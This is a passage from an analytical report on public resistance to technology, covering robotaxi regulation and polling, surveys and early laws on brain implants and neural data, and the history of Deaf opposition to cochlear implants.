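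Minneapolis shows how weak a city's position is without the support of the governor or mayor. Its council voted 7–6 to require a licensed human monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. On paper, this would have put the machine's driving under human review. FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis* reports that the monitor would also have earned at least the city's minimum rates for rideshare drivers, and that supporters spoke of protecting the work of more than 10,000 drivers. Waymo called the requirement a "de facto ban", since paying a monitor would remove most of the saving from not having a driver. The mayor vetoed the ordinance and the council could not override him, according to Mass Transit's *St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo*. Neighbouring St. Paul voted 7–0 for a study before writing any rules.

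Washington, DC has been considering a compromise that would allow commercial robotaxi service but limit each operator to 200 cars, according to Dagens PS's *Robottaxin är nu verklighet och motståndet växer*. Suggested fees would fund public transport and support workers who lose their jobs. Unlike a rule about crash rates, these measures would steer the technology in a way that directly addresses the drivers' complaint.

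### Does living with robotaxis change minds?

National surveys don't show resistance to robotaxis fading, though supporters expect it to as people get used to them. AAA, the American motoring association, has long asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. JD Power, a market research company, scores confidence out of 100. The AAA figures below come from Fortune (2017), Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. The JD Power figures come from JD Power (2023) and its *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026).

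| Year | Afraid to ride (AAA) | Confidence index (JD Power) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78%, later 63% | – |
| 2019 | over 70% | – |
| 2021 | – | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 39 |
| 2023 | 68% | 37 |
| 2024 | 66% | 39 |
| 2025 | about 60% | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 |

AAA's recent surveys also count drivers who are unsure (25% in 2024), so the early and late figures may not be fully comparable. A larger problem is that national opinion probably reflects news stories more than experience. Only 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car as of February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

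Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports a much higher figure, 18%, from a survey by the car-services company Cox Automotive. That is hard to believe. The difference from Pew's figure would mean about 35 million new riders since February, but at half a million rides a week Waymo would have provided only about 16 million rides, many to regular customers. Some of Cox's respondents may have been thinking of a car with driver assistance.

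People who have ridden in a robotaxi are more comfortable with the idea. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*, and about 7% had ridden. Among riders, 72% said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. This gap may partly reflect who was willing to ride in the first place. Among adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with only some college.

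Self-selection could in principle explain the whole gap. About 25% of adults were comfortable with riding alone. If riding changed nobody's mind, the survey's figures would imply that about 20% of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with under 3% of uncomfortable people. Comfortable people would then be about eight times as likely to have tried a robotaxi, which is a smaller ratio than the one between the two age groups.

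Riding in a robotaxi probably still changes some people's minds. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of the riders in the Cox survey said their view had improved after a ride. This is better evidence than a comparison with other people because the riders were describing a change in their own views. But people don't reliably remember their earlier opinions, and the most fearful people never took a ride.

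Non-riders in cities with robotaxis can help show how exposure affects confidence, because they have seen the cars without choosing to use them. ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* reports that in a 2024 JD Power study, 34% of these non-riders were confident about riding in a self-driving car, compared with 20% of the general public without that experience and 76% of riders. Part of the 14-point difference between the first two groups may come from who lives in those cities. The Marist Poll found in July 2025 that 31% of big-city residents were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 3% in small towns. However, the keenest residents had already become riders, so they weren't counted as non-riders, which would make the effect of exposure look smaller than it was.

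San Francisco has the closest thing to a before-and-after test. In September 2023, a month after the state's decision, 44% of voters supported letting driverless cars carry passengers in the city and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, support had risen to 67% and opposition had fallen to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is a local campaign group that favours the cars, and it describes its method only for the second poll. But a later San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters also found more favourable than unfavourable views. In that poll, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% called them a bad thing and 39% had mixed feelings.

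JD Power's national index barely moved while support in San Francisco rose by 23 points, so the cause was probably local. The obvious possibility is daily exposure to robotaxis. Another is Cruise's departure, since the company that had caused the worst trouble was gone by the time voters gave their views in 2025.

Riding in a robotaxi doesn't seem to change what people want to control. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take over the car manually if something goes wrong, which robotaxi passengers can't do. Just as many want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want both, even though they had come to trust the driving.

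### What a local refusal can do

Refusal in New York and Massachusetts has protected drivers there from robotaxi competition, at least for now. It hasn't visibly slowed Waymo elsewhere. The company operated in 10 cities in June 2026, by Popa's count, and in 15 metropolitan areas by the autumn. Its website lists 17 more places it plans to enter. Waymo has only about 4,000 cars and can send each new one to a place that allows it, so it loses little from a refusal except the most profitable rides in that city.

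This could change if Waymo reaches its reported target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Once it has met demand in the cities that accept robotaxis, it will have more to gain from New York's passengers, and the state could demand stricter terms than Hochul's $1 million fee. Waiting also lets officials learn from other cities' accidents and write rules about ambulances before the cars arrive instead of five years later. But New Yorkers will ride in robotaxis when they visit other cities, and some will then want them in New York.

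An accident could disrupt robotaxi service in more places than any local refusal could. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, almost its whole fleet, after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. A collision in one city ended Cruise's service, and a comparable failure at Waymo would now affect passengers in 15 metropolitan areas.

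## Brain implants: what people say they would accept, and the first laws

Nobody can yet buy a brain implant that makes a healthy person think faster, so pollsters asking about augmentation have to describe an imaginary device, and the answers depend a good deal on the description. By contrast, San Franciscans polled about robotaxis in 2025 had been watching them for years.

### Two surveys that don't make a trend

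In March 2016, Pew Research Center (2016) surveyed 4,726 American adults about a surgically implanted chip that would give healthy people a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information". Of those surveyed, 69% were very or somewhat worried about the idea, and 66% would not want such a chip themselves, while 32% would.

In November 2021 Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults about a chip that would let people process information "far more quickly and accurately". *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in 2022, reports that 78% would not want this chip and 20% would. Widespread use would be a bad idea for society according to 56%, while 13% thought it would be a good idea and 31% weren't sure.

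Refusal was 12 points higher in 2021 than in 2016, but the difference may not all reflect a change in opinion. It is too large to be sampling error, which in 2016 was about two points either way, but the two surveys described different chips. The 2016 chip would also have helped people concentrate, which many healthy people wish they could do better. The 2021 chip only processed information, which sounds more like a computer's job. The 2016 survey was also about biomedical enhancement, while the 2021 survey covered AI as well, so some respondents in 2021 may still have been thinking about AI when they reached the questions on chips.

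Other answers moved in the same direction. In 2016, Americans were closely divided on whether enhancements like these were "meddling with nature", but in 2021, 63% said so of brain chips and 35% disagreed. Opinion may really have hardened, but the new description could also have shifted both answers. The safest conclusion is that about two-thirds or more refused the chip each time.

### Purpose and degree

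Most Americans who would refuse a brain chip for themselves want paralysed people to have one. In the 2021 survey, 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and only 8% opposed them. Using implants to treat age-related mental decline had the support of 64%. Support was much lower where the question named no medical need. Only 25% favoured using implants to search the internet by thought alone, while 42% opposed it.

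Respondents were split on implants that turn thoughts into text, with 32% in favour and 34% against. People who can no longer speak or type need this technology, and Neuralink is testing it. But the question didn't mention patients, so many respondents presumably pictured healthy people using the implants, for example to dictate emails at work.

Support for treating age-related decline may matter more than support for helping paralysed people. Almost everyone who lives long enough loses some memory and mental speed. A chip that gave a healthy 75-year-old the memory she had at 50 could pass as therapy, and a company could sell it to millions of people without having to defend augmentation.

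People also care how much a technology would enhance them. The 2016 survey asked about synthetic blood, a hypothetical transfusion that would give healthy people much greater speed, strength and stamina. It was about as unpopular as the chip: 63% said they would not want it and 35% said they would. But 47% thought it would be an appropriate use of technology if it only brought people up to their own peak abilities, compared with 28% if it took them far above any human known to date. Answers about brain implants and gene editing for babies followed the same pattern. About half of respondents would have wanted gene editing to protect a baby from disease.

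Robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears, drew the mildest reaction. The 2021 survey described exoskeletons with built-in AI that would make manual workers much stronger. Roughly a third of Americans said their widespread use would be a good idea for society and roughly a quarter said it would be a bad one, with most of the rest unsure. The reaction may have been milder largely because a worker can take an exoskeleton off at the end of a shift.

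### Why people refuse

In 2021, 63% said that brain chips cross "a line we should not cross." Religion plays a large part in this view. Among highly religious people, 81% gave this answer, compared with half of those with little religious commitment. Among atheists, 61% took the opposite view, that people always try to better themselves and a chip is no different.

Yet 59% of all respondents said they would find brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% if nobody needed surgery. The 59% and the 63% who think chips cross a line add up to 122%, so at least a fifth of Americans must hold both views. Some of them may still refuse a chip with an off switch, even if they find it more acceptable than one without. An off switch gives the user control without making the chip any more natural, and control also made people in Dietvorst's experiments much readier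 to accept a statistical model.

Many of the other worries are about how well the chips work, and better engineering might reduce them. About half of respondents expected that if chips became widespread, hackers would get at people's information "a lot" of the time, and about half expected unwanted changes to the brain as often. Eighty-three percent wanted regulators to test these chips to a higher standard than other medical devices.

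Objections about fairness are harder to resolve through engineering. In 2021, 57% of respondents thought widespread use would widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, and 10% thought it would narrow it. Six in ten expected that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if others had one. A safer and more effective chip would increase that pressure, just as better robotaxis are a greater threat to taxi drivers' jobs.

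Most respondents (62%) thought chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, and 59% expected new inventions and solutions to problems. But only 24% thought chips would improve people's decisions, while 31% thought they would make decisions worse.

Whether people wanted a chip also didn't always match what they thought of chips in general. More people wanted one for themselves (20%) than thought widespread use would be good for society (13%), so at least 7% wanted one without expecting that benefit. And 35% saw chips as ordinary self-improvement, so at least 15% saw them that way but didn't want one.

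### Outside the United States

YouGov (2024) asked adults in 17 countries and territories that February whether they would consider having a computer chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the market. One in five would. Men (25%) were more willing than women (15%), and the differences between places were larger still:

| Place | Would consider a chip |
|---|---|
| India | 38% |
| Indonesia | 35% |
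| United Arab Emirates | 35% |
| Italy | 20% |
| Poland | 20% |
| United States | 11% |
| Great Britain | 11% |

The Indian sample came only from cities and the Indonesian one only from people online, so these figures probably overstate enthusiasm in the two countries as a whole. Even so, the gap with Britain is too wide to dismiss. It could make augmentation harder to stop, because a company that met a hostile public in Britain or America could look for its first customers in Mumbai or Dubai.

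In 2024, only 11% of Americans said they would consider a brain chip, whereas 20% had said in 2021 that they wanted one. This is surprising because considering a chip commits a person to less than wanting one. News about Neuralink, whose earlier experiments on monkeys had been controversial, may have put some people off. A more likely reason is that the 2021 question described the chip as making thinking faster and more accurate, while YouGov's 2024 question, as published, mentioned no benefit.

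There is still little detailed research outside the United States. In *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet thoroughly studied British public opinion. According to a Chinese study, *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology*, people in long interviews sometimes start by accepting the technology and end by rejecting it. People who answer a poll quickly may likewise change their minds after an hour of thinking about surgery, batteries and who gets the data.

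Devices that need no surgery appeal to more people. In a survey of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 39% were interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026). The firm invests in technology and stands to gain if it finds customers, and people who say they are interested may not go on to use a device. But the result fits the earlier finding that surgery puts many people off.

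### Who has an implant at the end of 2026

Only hundreds of people worldwide have received a brain-computer implant, according to NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy*. The table lists four of the best-known devices, with figures from Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), the Russian report *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026), Paradromics (2026), Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* and the Chinese trade site 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026).

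| Device | People | Condition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | Paralysis or loss of speech | Permission for a pivotal trial |
| Synchron's Stentrode | 10 with the first version | Paralysis | Recruitment paused for the second version |
| Paradromics' Connexus | First long-term user in June 2026 | Severe motor impairment | Early trial |
| NEO (China) | 36 in trials, plus 12 prescriptions | Paralysis from a neck injury | On sale |

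None of these devices is available to healthy people, even in a trial. Neuralink's new study, LINK, has the narrowest entry criteria and will take only American adults severely paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), they must also have little or no use of their hands, have a reliable caregiver and be ready to take part for about 24 months.

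China has gone furthest towards ordinary medical use. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, the first device of its kind to reach the market anywhere. A surgeon places a coin-sized implant outside the brain's protective membrane, and software turns its signals into commands for an air-powered glove that lets patients grip a cup. NEO is a therapy, because it restores a grip the patient had lost, although its official English name includes "hand motor augmentation". About 120 people in China have had some kind of brain-computer interface implanted for more than a month, according to the scientist Hong Bo, whom 科技区角 cites. That total covers several teams, so it is little help in comparing any one Chinese device with Neuralink's.

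A pivotal trial is the large study that a regulator uses to decide whether to allow sales. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, warns that permission to run one is not approval of the implant. After the trial, Neuralink must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, whose review could take 12 to 18 months. If the company waits for participants to complete their 24 months in the trial, it would be unlikely to sell the implant to ALS patients before the end of 2029.

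Musk himself predicts faster progress. On the last day of 2025 he promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery during 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Neuralink had 21 participants in late January, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and the company reported "30+" in late November, which suggests one or two new participants a month.

The hardware also still fails in ways that healthy buyers would probably not accept. Within weeks of Noland Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads had pulled back from his brain tissue and he lost some control of the cursor. Neuralink restored much of it by changing how the software processed the signals, and says its device has caused no serious adverse events. Synchron reaches the brain through a vein in the neck, without opening the skull, but it stopped recruiting because of a fault in the cable between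 its implant and the electronics. The company says the fault does not endanger patients.

In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence and found it fragmented. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that nobody should yet treat any type of implant as generally safe. The possible benefit may well justify that uncertainty for someone who can't move or speak, but a healthy person would take the same risk with much less to gain.

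Companies nonetheless plan for healthy customers. In its mission statement, quoted in Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains*, Neuralink promises to help patients first and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Paradromics says its technology is designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities" and expects the same platform to allow direct interaction with AI. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that its implants are consistently safe in patients.

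### Musk's case for merging

Musk presents augmentation as a defence against AI. Mint's *Would you get a brain chip implant?* describes his plan to make more implants as part of an effort to ensure people can keep pace with superintelligent systems that might one day go wrong. He says people are held back by their slow connection to computers, which a direct link to the brain would speed up.

Current implants provide only half of such a link. Neuralink's device only reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, although Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". If Arbaugh asks a chatbot a question, he reads the answer on a screen.

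The speed of the half that exists gives some support to Musk's critics. Engineers measure it in bits per second, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices a person can communicate each second. According to Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, and several of the company's participants have reached that range. One passed 10 in his first week. This is remarkable for people who can't move their hands, but it offers little to anyone who can already use a mouse.

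In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that a better implant would not help much, and suggest that Musk could just as well use a telephone. They estimated how much information people handle when they type, talk, play video games or memorise packs of cards, and got about 10 bits per second for nearly everything. The senses take in around a billion bits per second. If they are right, the bottleneck is in deliberate thought, and most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused.

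A defender of merging could reply that this estimate counts only what people do deliberately. An implant might work below awareness, for instance by supplying a forgotten name or drawing attention to a mistake. That would avoid the bottleneck, but users would find it very hard to tell a helpful prompt from a decision the machine had already made. People who object to delegating decisions would have more reason to worry about such a device than about a chatbot, whose advice they can at least read before following.

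Timing is another problem with merging as a defence against AI. AI systems improve from month to month, while Neuralink's implant could not plausibly go on sale, even to ALS patients, for about three years. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people soon would need an earlier defence. Merging makes more sense if AI progresses more slowly, but people would then also have more time to find other ways of keeping control.

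### Laws about brain data

The first laws on neurotechnology mostly govern what companies do with brain recordings. When these laws were passed, headsets that record the brain from outside the skull were already on sale, but no one had bought augmentation or been harmed by it.

Chile acted first, amending its constitution in October 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, the legislature must set conditions and restrictions on the use of such technology on people, and protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Chile could use the amendment as the basis for limits on augmentation, but the amendment itself sets none and leaves adults free to seek an implant.

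Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, then used it to sue Emotiv, an American company. He had bought an Emotiv headset that records electrical activity through the scalp. The company stored his recordings and kept the right to use them for research in anonymised form, and it argued that he had agreed to its terms. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The judges held that research on brain data required specific consent, beyond a customer's general acceptance of terms. They also told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the headset met the rules for sale in Chile. The ruling restricts what a company may do with the data, and perhaps whether it may sell an unreviewed product, but it does not address whether a healthy person may use technology to improve her mind.

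Colorado and California passed the first American state laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. All four add this data to existing privacy laws, and none restricts augmentation, but they leave different gaps. Colorado's law covers biological data only if a company uses it, or means to use it, to identify someone, so it might not apply to a headset maker that guesses customers' moods. California's covers signals from nerves anywhere in the body, which would include those a wristband reads from the arm, while Connecticut's covers only the brain and spinal cord. California mainly gives people rights to see, delete and limit the use of their data, while Colorado requires consent before a company processes it.

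UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It comes closer to addressing augmentation because it advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing. It also warns against employers using the technology to monitor productivity. Governments can ignore the recommendation without penalty.

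Some older American laws may do more for people who don't want an implant. Several states have banned employers from requiring workers to have microchips or other implanted devices, according to Pew Research Center. These laws only partly address the fear of pressure that six in ten Americans expressed, because an employer who can't require an implant could still promote the people who have one.

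Ordinary medical regulation keeps augmentation off the market. An implant needs the FDA's approval whether its buyer is ill or healthy, and the company has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks for the people who will use it. That is very hard to show when healthy people would be having brain surgery just to move a cursor faster. But the FDA has approved breast implants for cosmetic enlargement, so it could in theory approve a brain chip for healthy adults if the chip were safe and useful enough. China's medical regulator has also taken charge of brain-computer interfaces, and in June 2026 it published principles for classifying them, according to *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026).

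Approving an implant as a therapy could also lead to its use for augmentation. American doctors may prescribe an approved product for purposes the regulator never reviewed, and healthy people already use modafinil and Ritalin this way to concentrate. Once an implant is on sale for ALS, a wealthy patient with no serious illness might find a surgeon willing to call his forgetfulness a disorder. The cost, the risk of a lawsuit and any conditions the FDA attached to its approval would make this much rarer than a prescription for pills. Still, the first augmented people could get their implants without any public decision to allow augmentation.

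Americans would probably struggle to agree on a stricter law. If brain chips became widespread, 64% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic would worry more that government would regulate them too little, while 62% of Republicans and people who lean Republican would worry more about too much regulation.

### How well refusal predicts behaviour

Many Deaf people opposed cochlear implants, which surgeons now fit routinely. Supporters of augmentation expect public refusal of brain chips to fade in a similar way once a real product exists. They can argue that respondents were judging a device that had no price or track record and that nobody they knew had used happily. Most respondents also said they would find the device more acceptable without surgery or with an off switch, and engineers may eventually provide both. The choices of Arbaugh and other patients don't show whether public refusal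 will fade, because these patients had surgery to recover something they had lost.

Hypothetical answers can also be wrong in the other direction, because people often promise to pay more than they later do. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) compared experiments using hypothetical and real money and found that the typical hypothetical payment was about a third higher than the real one. Some of the 20% who would want a chip would surely change their minds when a surgeon explained that the operation involves opening the skull.

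The polls are therefore a weak guide to how many people would eventually buy an implant. They are more useful for showing which version people would resist least. A company guided by them would start with a device for failing memory in old age, avoid surgery if possible, and let users switch the device off. If public opinion leads companies to make these choices, resistance will have shaped the technology even if it never stops it.

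Majority refusal is also less of an obstacle to a product than to a proposal in a referendum. Twenty per cent of American adults is more than 50 million people. If one in a hundred of them got an implant, half a million Americans would have one, and if it worked, many of them would probably be in ambitious, competitive jobs. Their colleagues would then face the pressure that most people told pollsters they expected, and would have to reconsider their answer with their careers at stake.

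## Cochlear implants and the opposition of Deaf communities

The cochlear implant is the most successful device for connecting electronics to human nerves. It had about a million users by 2022, according to *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022). It met organised opposition, much of it from deaf people. Unlike Neuralink's implant, it has been on sale for more than four decades, long enough to see what its opponents achieved.

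A cochlear implant replaces the function of sensory cells in the ear that a person has lost or never had. A microphone worn behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor splits it into bands by pitch. A transmitter sends the result to a receiver that a surgeon has placed under the skin. The receiver turns it into electrical pulses and sends them to a row of electrodes inside the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear. The electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve at different places for different pitches, roughly as in a healthy ear.

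A cochlear implant's signal is cruder than natural hearing, so users need a long course of speech therapy, as John Lantos explains in *Ethics for the Pediatrician*. Adults who went deaf after learning to talk can fill some of the gaps from memory, but a child born deaf has to learn a spoken language from the implant's signal. Users now score 70–80% on average on sentence-recognition tests in a quiet room.

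### A missing function or a minority language

Ear surgeons regarded the implant as therapy because it supplied a missing function. Many Deaf people denied that anything was missing and considered themselves a linguistic minority. (The capital letter marks people who use a sign language and belong to a community built around it, which excludes many people with hearing loss.) Deaf people also had reason to distrust plans to make them speak.

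Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had argued that deaf children should learn to speak and read lips because he thought signing would isolate them from hearing people. He also wanted to ban marriages between deaf people. Many schools forbade signing in the early twentieth century. But people can read only about a third of English sounds from the lips, and a report to Congress in 1964 called this kind of education a "dismal failure". When surgeons began to offer deaf children an implant followed by years of speech training, many Deaf people saw this as a return to the old policy with better technology.

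### From condemnation to acceptance

In June 1990 the FDA approved an implant for children aged 2 to 17, after its manufacturer submitted results from 200 children. In *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision. It argued that there was no evidence that implants helped children who had gone deaf early, and that nobody had studied the effects on their mental health or their later lives as deaf adults. The FDA had formally consulted surgeons, speech scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no organisation of deaf people. The association wanted the FDA to withdraw its approval and hospitals to refuse the operation.

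Better results and wider consultation could have answered those objections, but not the association's most controversial one, that society should not "change a child biologically so he or she will belong to the majority", even if this made the child's life easier. The paper therefore combined performance-based and principle-based resistance.

In France, opponents of cochlear implants held street protests. Vennetier (2020), in *Implantation cochléaire et régulation juridique*, describes a group called Sourds en Colère ("Angry Deaf People"), which borrowed its methods from the AIDS campaigners of Act Up-Paris. In October 1993 it protested in Lyon against an information day that surgeons were holding for parents of deaf children. Protesters carried placards with pictures of guinea pigs and a banner denouncing "ethnic cleansing". At the group's demonstrations, people in bloodstained white coats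 pretended to drill into the skulls of young deaf people. Alexis Estève had received an implant at 12 and gone through two breakdowns and a second operation. He smashed his device with a hammer in Lyon.

Sourds en Colère wanted to end implants in children altogether, but it made a narrower legal argument. In May 1994 it joined doctors and other associations in petitioning the national ethics committee to treat these implants as experiments, which would need prior review under a 1988 law. Vennetier suspects that the group chose this argument mainly because it might work. Moral opponents of AI also tend to give practical reasons.

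The government had already rejected a ban. The social affairs ministry, answering a question from the deputy Alain Bocquet (1993), wrote that some patients had done well and that families should be free to choose. In its *Avis sur l'implant cochléaire chez l'enfant sourd pré-lingual* (1994), the ethics committee (CCNE) refused to require prior review but accepted much of what the petitioners had argued about language. Doctors had followed implanted children for four years at most and could not tell whether they would learn to talk well. The committee therefore recommended that these children also learn sign language, and that parents receive written information about the implant and hear about signing and Deaf associations.

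The American association had asked for a conference on the ethics of giving children cochlear implants. According to Lantos, the National Institutes of Health instead held one on the technology in 1995, with no representative of Deaf culture on the panel.

In 2000 the association replaced its position paper with one reproduced in CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), the transcript of a conference call. The association now respected parents' right to choose an implant, which it called a tool and "not a cure". It no longer argued that changing a child in this way was wrong in itself. But it still urged parents to sign with implanted children, and it maintained that parents of children born deaf had reasonable grounds to decline one.

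I. King Jordan, a former president of Gallaudet University, which was founded to teach deaf students, attributed the change to bad press and criticism from moderates in the deaf community. Lantos adds that follow-up studies had by then answered some of the early questions. On the conference call, Karen Kirk, who spoke about implant results, recalled that the first children to get implants could understand very little speech by listening alone. The 1991 complaint about missing evidence was therefore reasonable.

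Children's results later improved, perhaps less because of the electronics than because surgeons had begun to operate on much younger children, and on some who still had a little hearing. Adults and children with a single implant recognise speech in quiet hardly better than users did in the early 1990s.

### Consent, language and identity

*Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market* reports that many Deaf people advised parents to wait until the child was a teenager and could decide, because an infant can't consent to surgery. Clinicians reply that parents who wait are also deciding for the child. Children learn spoken language most easily in their first years, so an implant can do much less for someone born deaf who gets it as a teenager. This is a good reason not to wait, but it doesn't mean that every child must have the operation. *Hearing Parents’ Voices* argues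 that a life without hearing may not be harmful enough to justify the state in overruling hearing parents who refuse.

The argument about language concerns children for whom the implant works poorly, who may grow up fluent in neither English nor sign language if nobody teaches them to sign. Harlan Lane, who led the group that wrote the 1991 paper, warned in a 1997 review that this could harm a child's intellectual and social development. Clinicians such as Melissourgou, Sideris and Nikolopoulos (2022), in *Entering the World of Sounds*, emphasise that the implant is these children's only means of hearing speech.

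Teaching an implanted child to sign would address both concerns, although hearing parents would have to learn a new language while raising a small child. Yet *The moral case for sign language education* reports that practitioners have discouraged parents from teaching these children to sign. In 1991 the association predicted that implanted children would still rely on signing at school, and it was at least partly right. Lantos writes that some implanted children manage well in the hearing world, but more need special help or use signs along with speech.

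The identity argument is more about the community than the individual child. If most deaf children grow up speaking, fewer people will sign, and some critics have called this "ethnocide". According to the association's 2000 paper, many people with implants sign and remain active in the Deaf community, which partly answers the concern. But Deaf Icelanders interviewed for *Deaf Identity Under Pressure* thought that fewer people were taking part as implants spread, and all of them were anxious about the future. These are impressions rather than counts, but losing even a few families could hurt a community as small as Iceland's. This loss affects people who never had the operation, so no parent can consent to it on their behalf, though a parent could fairly answer that a baby has no duty to keep a community going.

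### The people who decide can hear

The association itself says that at least 90% of deaf and hard-of-hearing children have hearing parents. *Children with cochlear implants* (Christiansen and Leigh, 2004) notes that these parents often have very little experience of deafness. They usually want their child to share the language they already speak.

This left Deaf opponents with little power over demand. The Deaf community was never unanimous, but even if every deaf parent had refused implants and every hearing parent had accepted them, about nine in ten deaf children would still have received one.

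Members of Deaf communities could try to persuade hearing parents. Many of the parents interviewed for *Pediatric Cochlear Implants* said that the implant centre had told them about Deaf objections, and most said that it had not presented the implant as a cure. One father recalled that the centre gave him literature but no real guidance, and that handing his child to a surgeon was "one of the hardest things I ever had to do". Some Deaf parents changed their minds about implants. A documentary released in 2000 showed one American couple refusing an implant for their daughter. They agreed to it in 2002, and the mother later got one herself.

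About 219,000 people worldwide had received implants by the end of 2010, including 28,400 American children, according to *Cochlear Implants*, a fact sheet from NIDCD, the American government's institute for deafness research. NIDCD put the total by the end of 2019 at 736,900 devices, including 65,000 in American children. The later figures count devices, and many people have two. If about 30% of devices are in such people, as *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake* (D’Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimates, roughly 630,000 people worldwide had received implants by then.

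The share of eligible people with an implant depends heavily on age. D'Haese and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison of six developed countries, in which fewer than 10% of eligible adults had one but the share of eligible children approached 100% in some countries. For 2019, they estimate that 20% or less of profoundly deaf people of all ages had an implant in most high-income countries, and 2.5% did worldwide. These figures are rough, partly because countries count differently. The researchers' affiliations also include MED-EL, an implant maker that would benefit from wider use.

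Eligible adults get implants less often than children do, but this is weak evidence of Deaf opinion because many of these adults lost their hearing late in life and don't sign. The association claimed in 1991 that deaf adults overwhelmingly declined implants, but D'Haese and colleagues attribute adults' low uptake to causes including limited funding, fear of surgery and professionals who don't know whom to refer. Money probably explains most of the worldwide figure. About 80% of people with hearing loss live in low- and middle-income countries, and an implant costs $40,000 to $60,000 in the United States without insurance, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*.

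### What the opposition changed

Deaf opponents did not stop children from getting implants. The FDA kept its approval in place and in 2000 allowed implants from 12 months of age, the same year the association softened its position. By 2007 France's health authority considered implants part of the treatment available to deaf adults and young children. In the countries where nearly all eligible children now get implants, any delay that protest caused was temporary.

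The opposition had a clearer effect on research and advice. Vennetier credits the French protests and petition with pushing the health ministry and two public agencies to evaluate the implants. The petition also led to the ethics committee's recommendation on sign language, although clinics may not have followed it. In the United States, Gallaudet held a conference in 2002 on how schools could combine implants and signing. Nussbaum, LaPorta and Hinger (2003) edited the proceedings, *Cochlear Implants and Sign Language*. Combining the two suited the association's new position, but the idea could also have come from teachers who found that implanted children still needed signs.

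Other effects have been claimed but not proven. *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market* blames the association's public comments in 2001 for confusing parents and professionals about the benefits of implants. Some families may have held back from implants as a result, but no one can tell from the comments alone how many did.

Changes in the law are also hard to attribute to the protests against implants. France recognised its sign language in 2005, and several American states have passed laws to track deaf children's early progress in language. These laws address the fear that a deaf child will grow up without a full language, but they do not restrict surgery. French Deaf activists had campaigned for recognition for years before the protests began, so they might have won it anyway.

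### How far the case applies to augmentation

The history of cochlear implants partly supports the expectation that resistance to brain chips will fade. Objections about poor results weakened when the results improved, and the largest American organisation that had opposed the implants then changed its position. But a deaf child has much more to lose by waiting than a healthy adult, who could let other people test a brain chip for ten years. Doctors also recommended cochlear implants, and in many countries public money paid for them.

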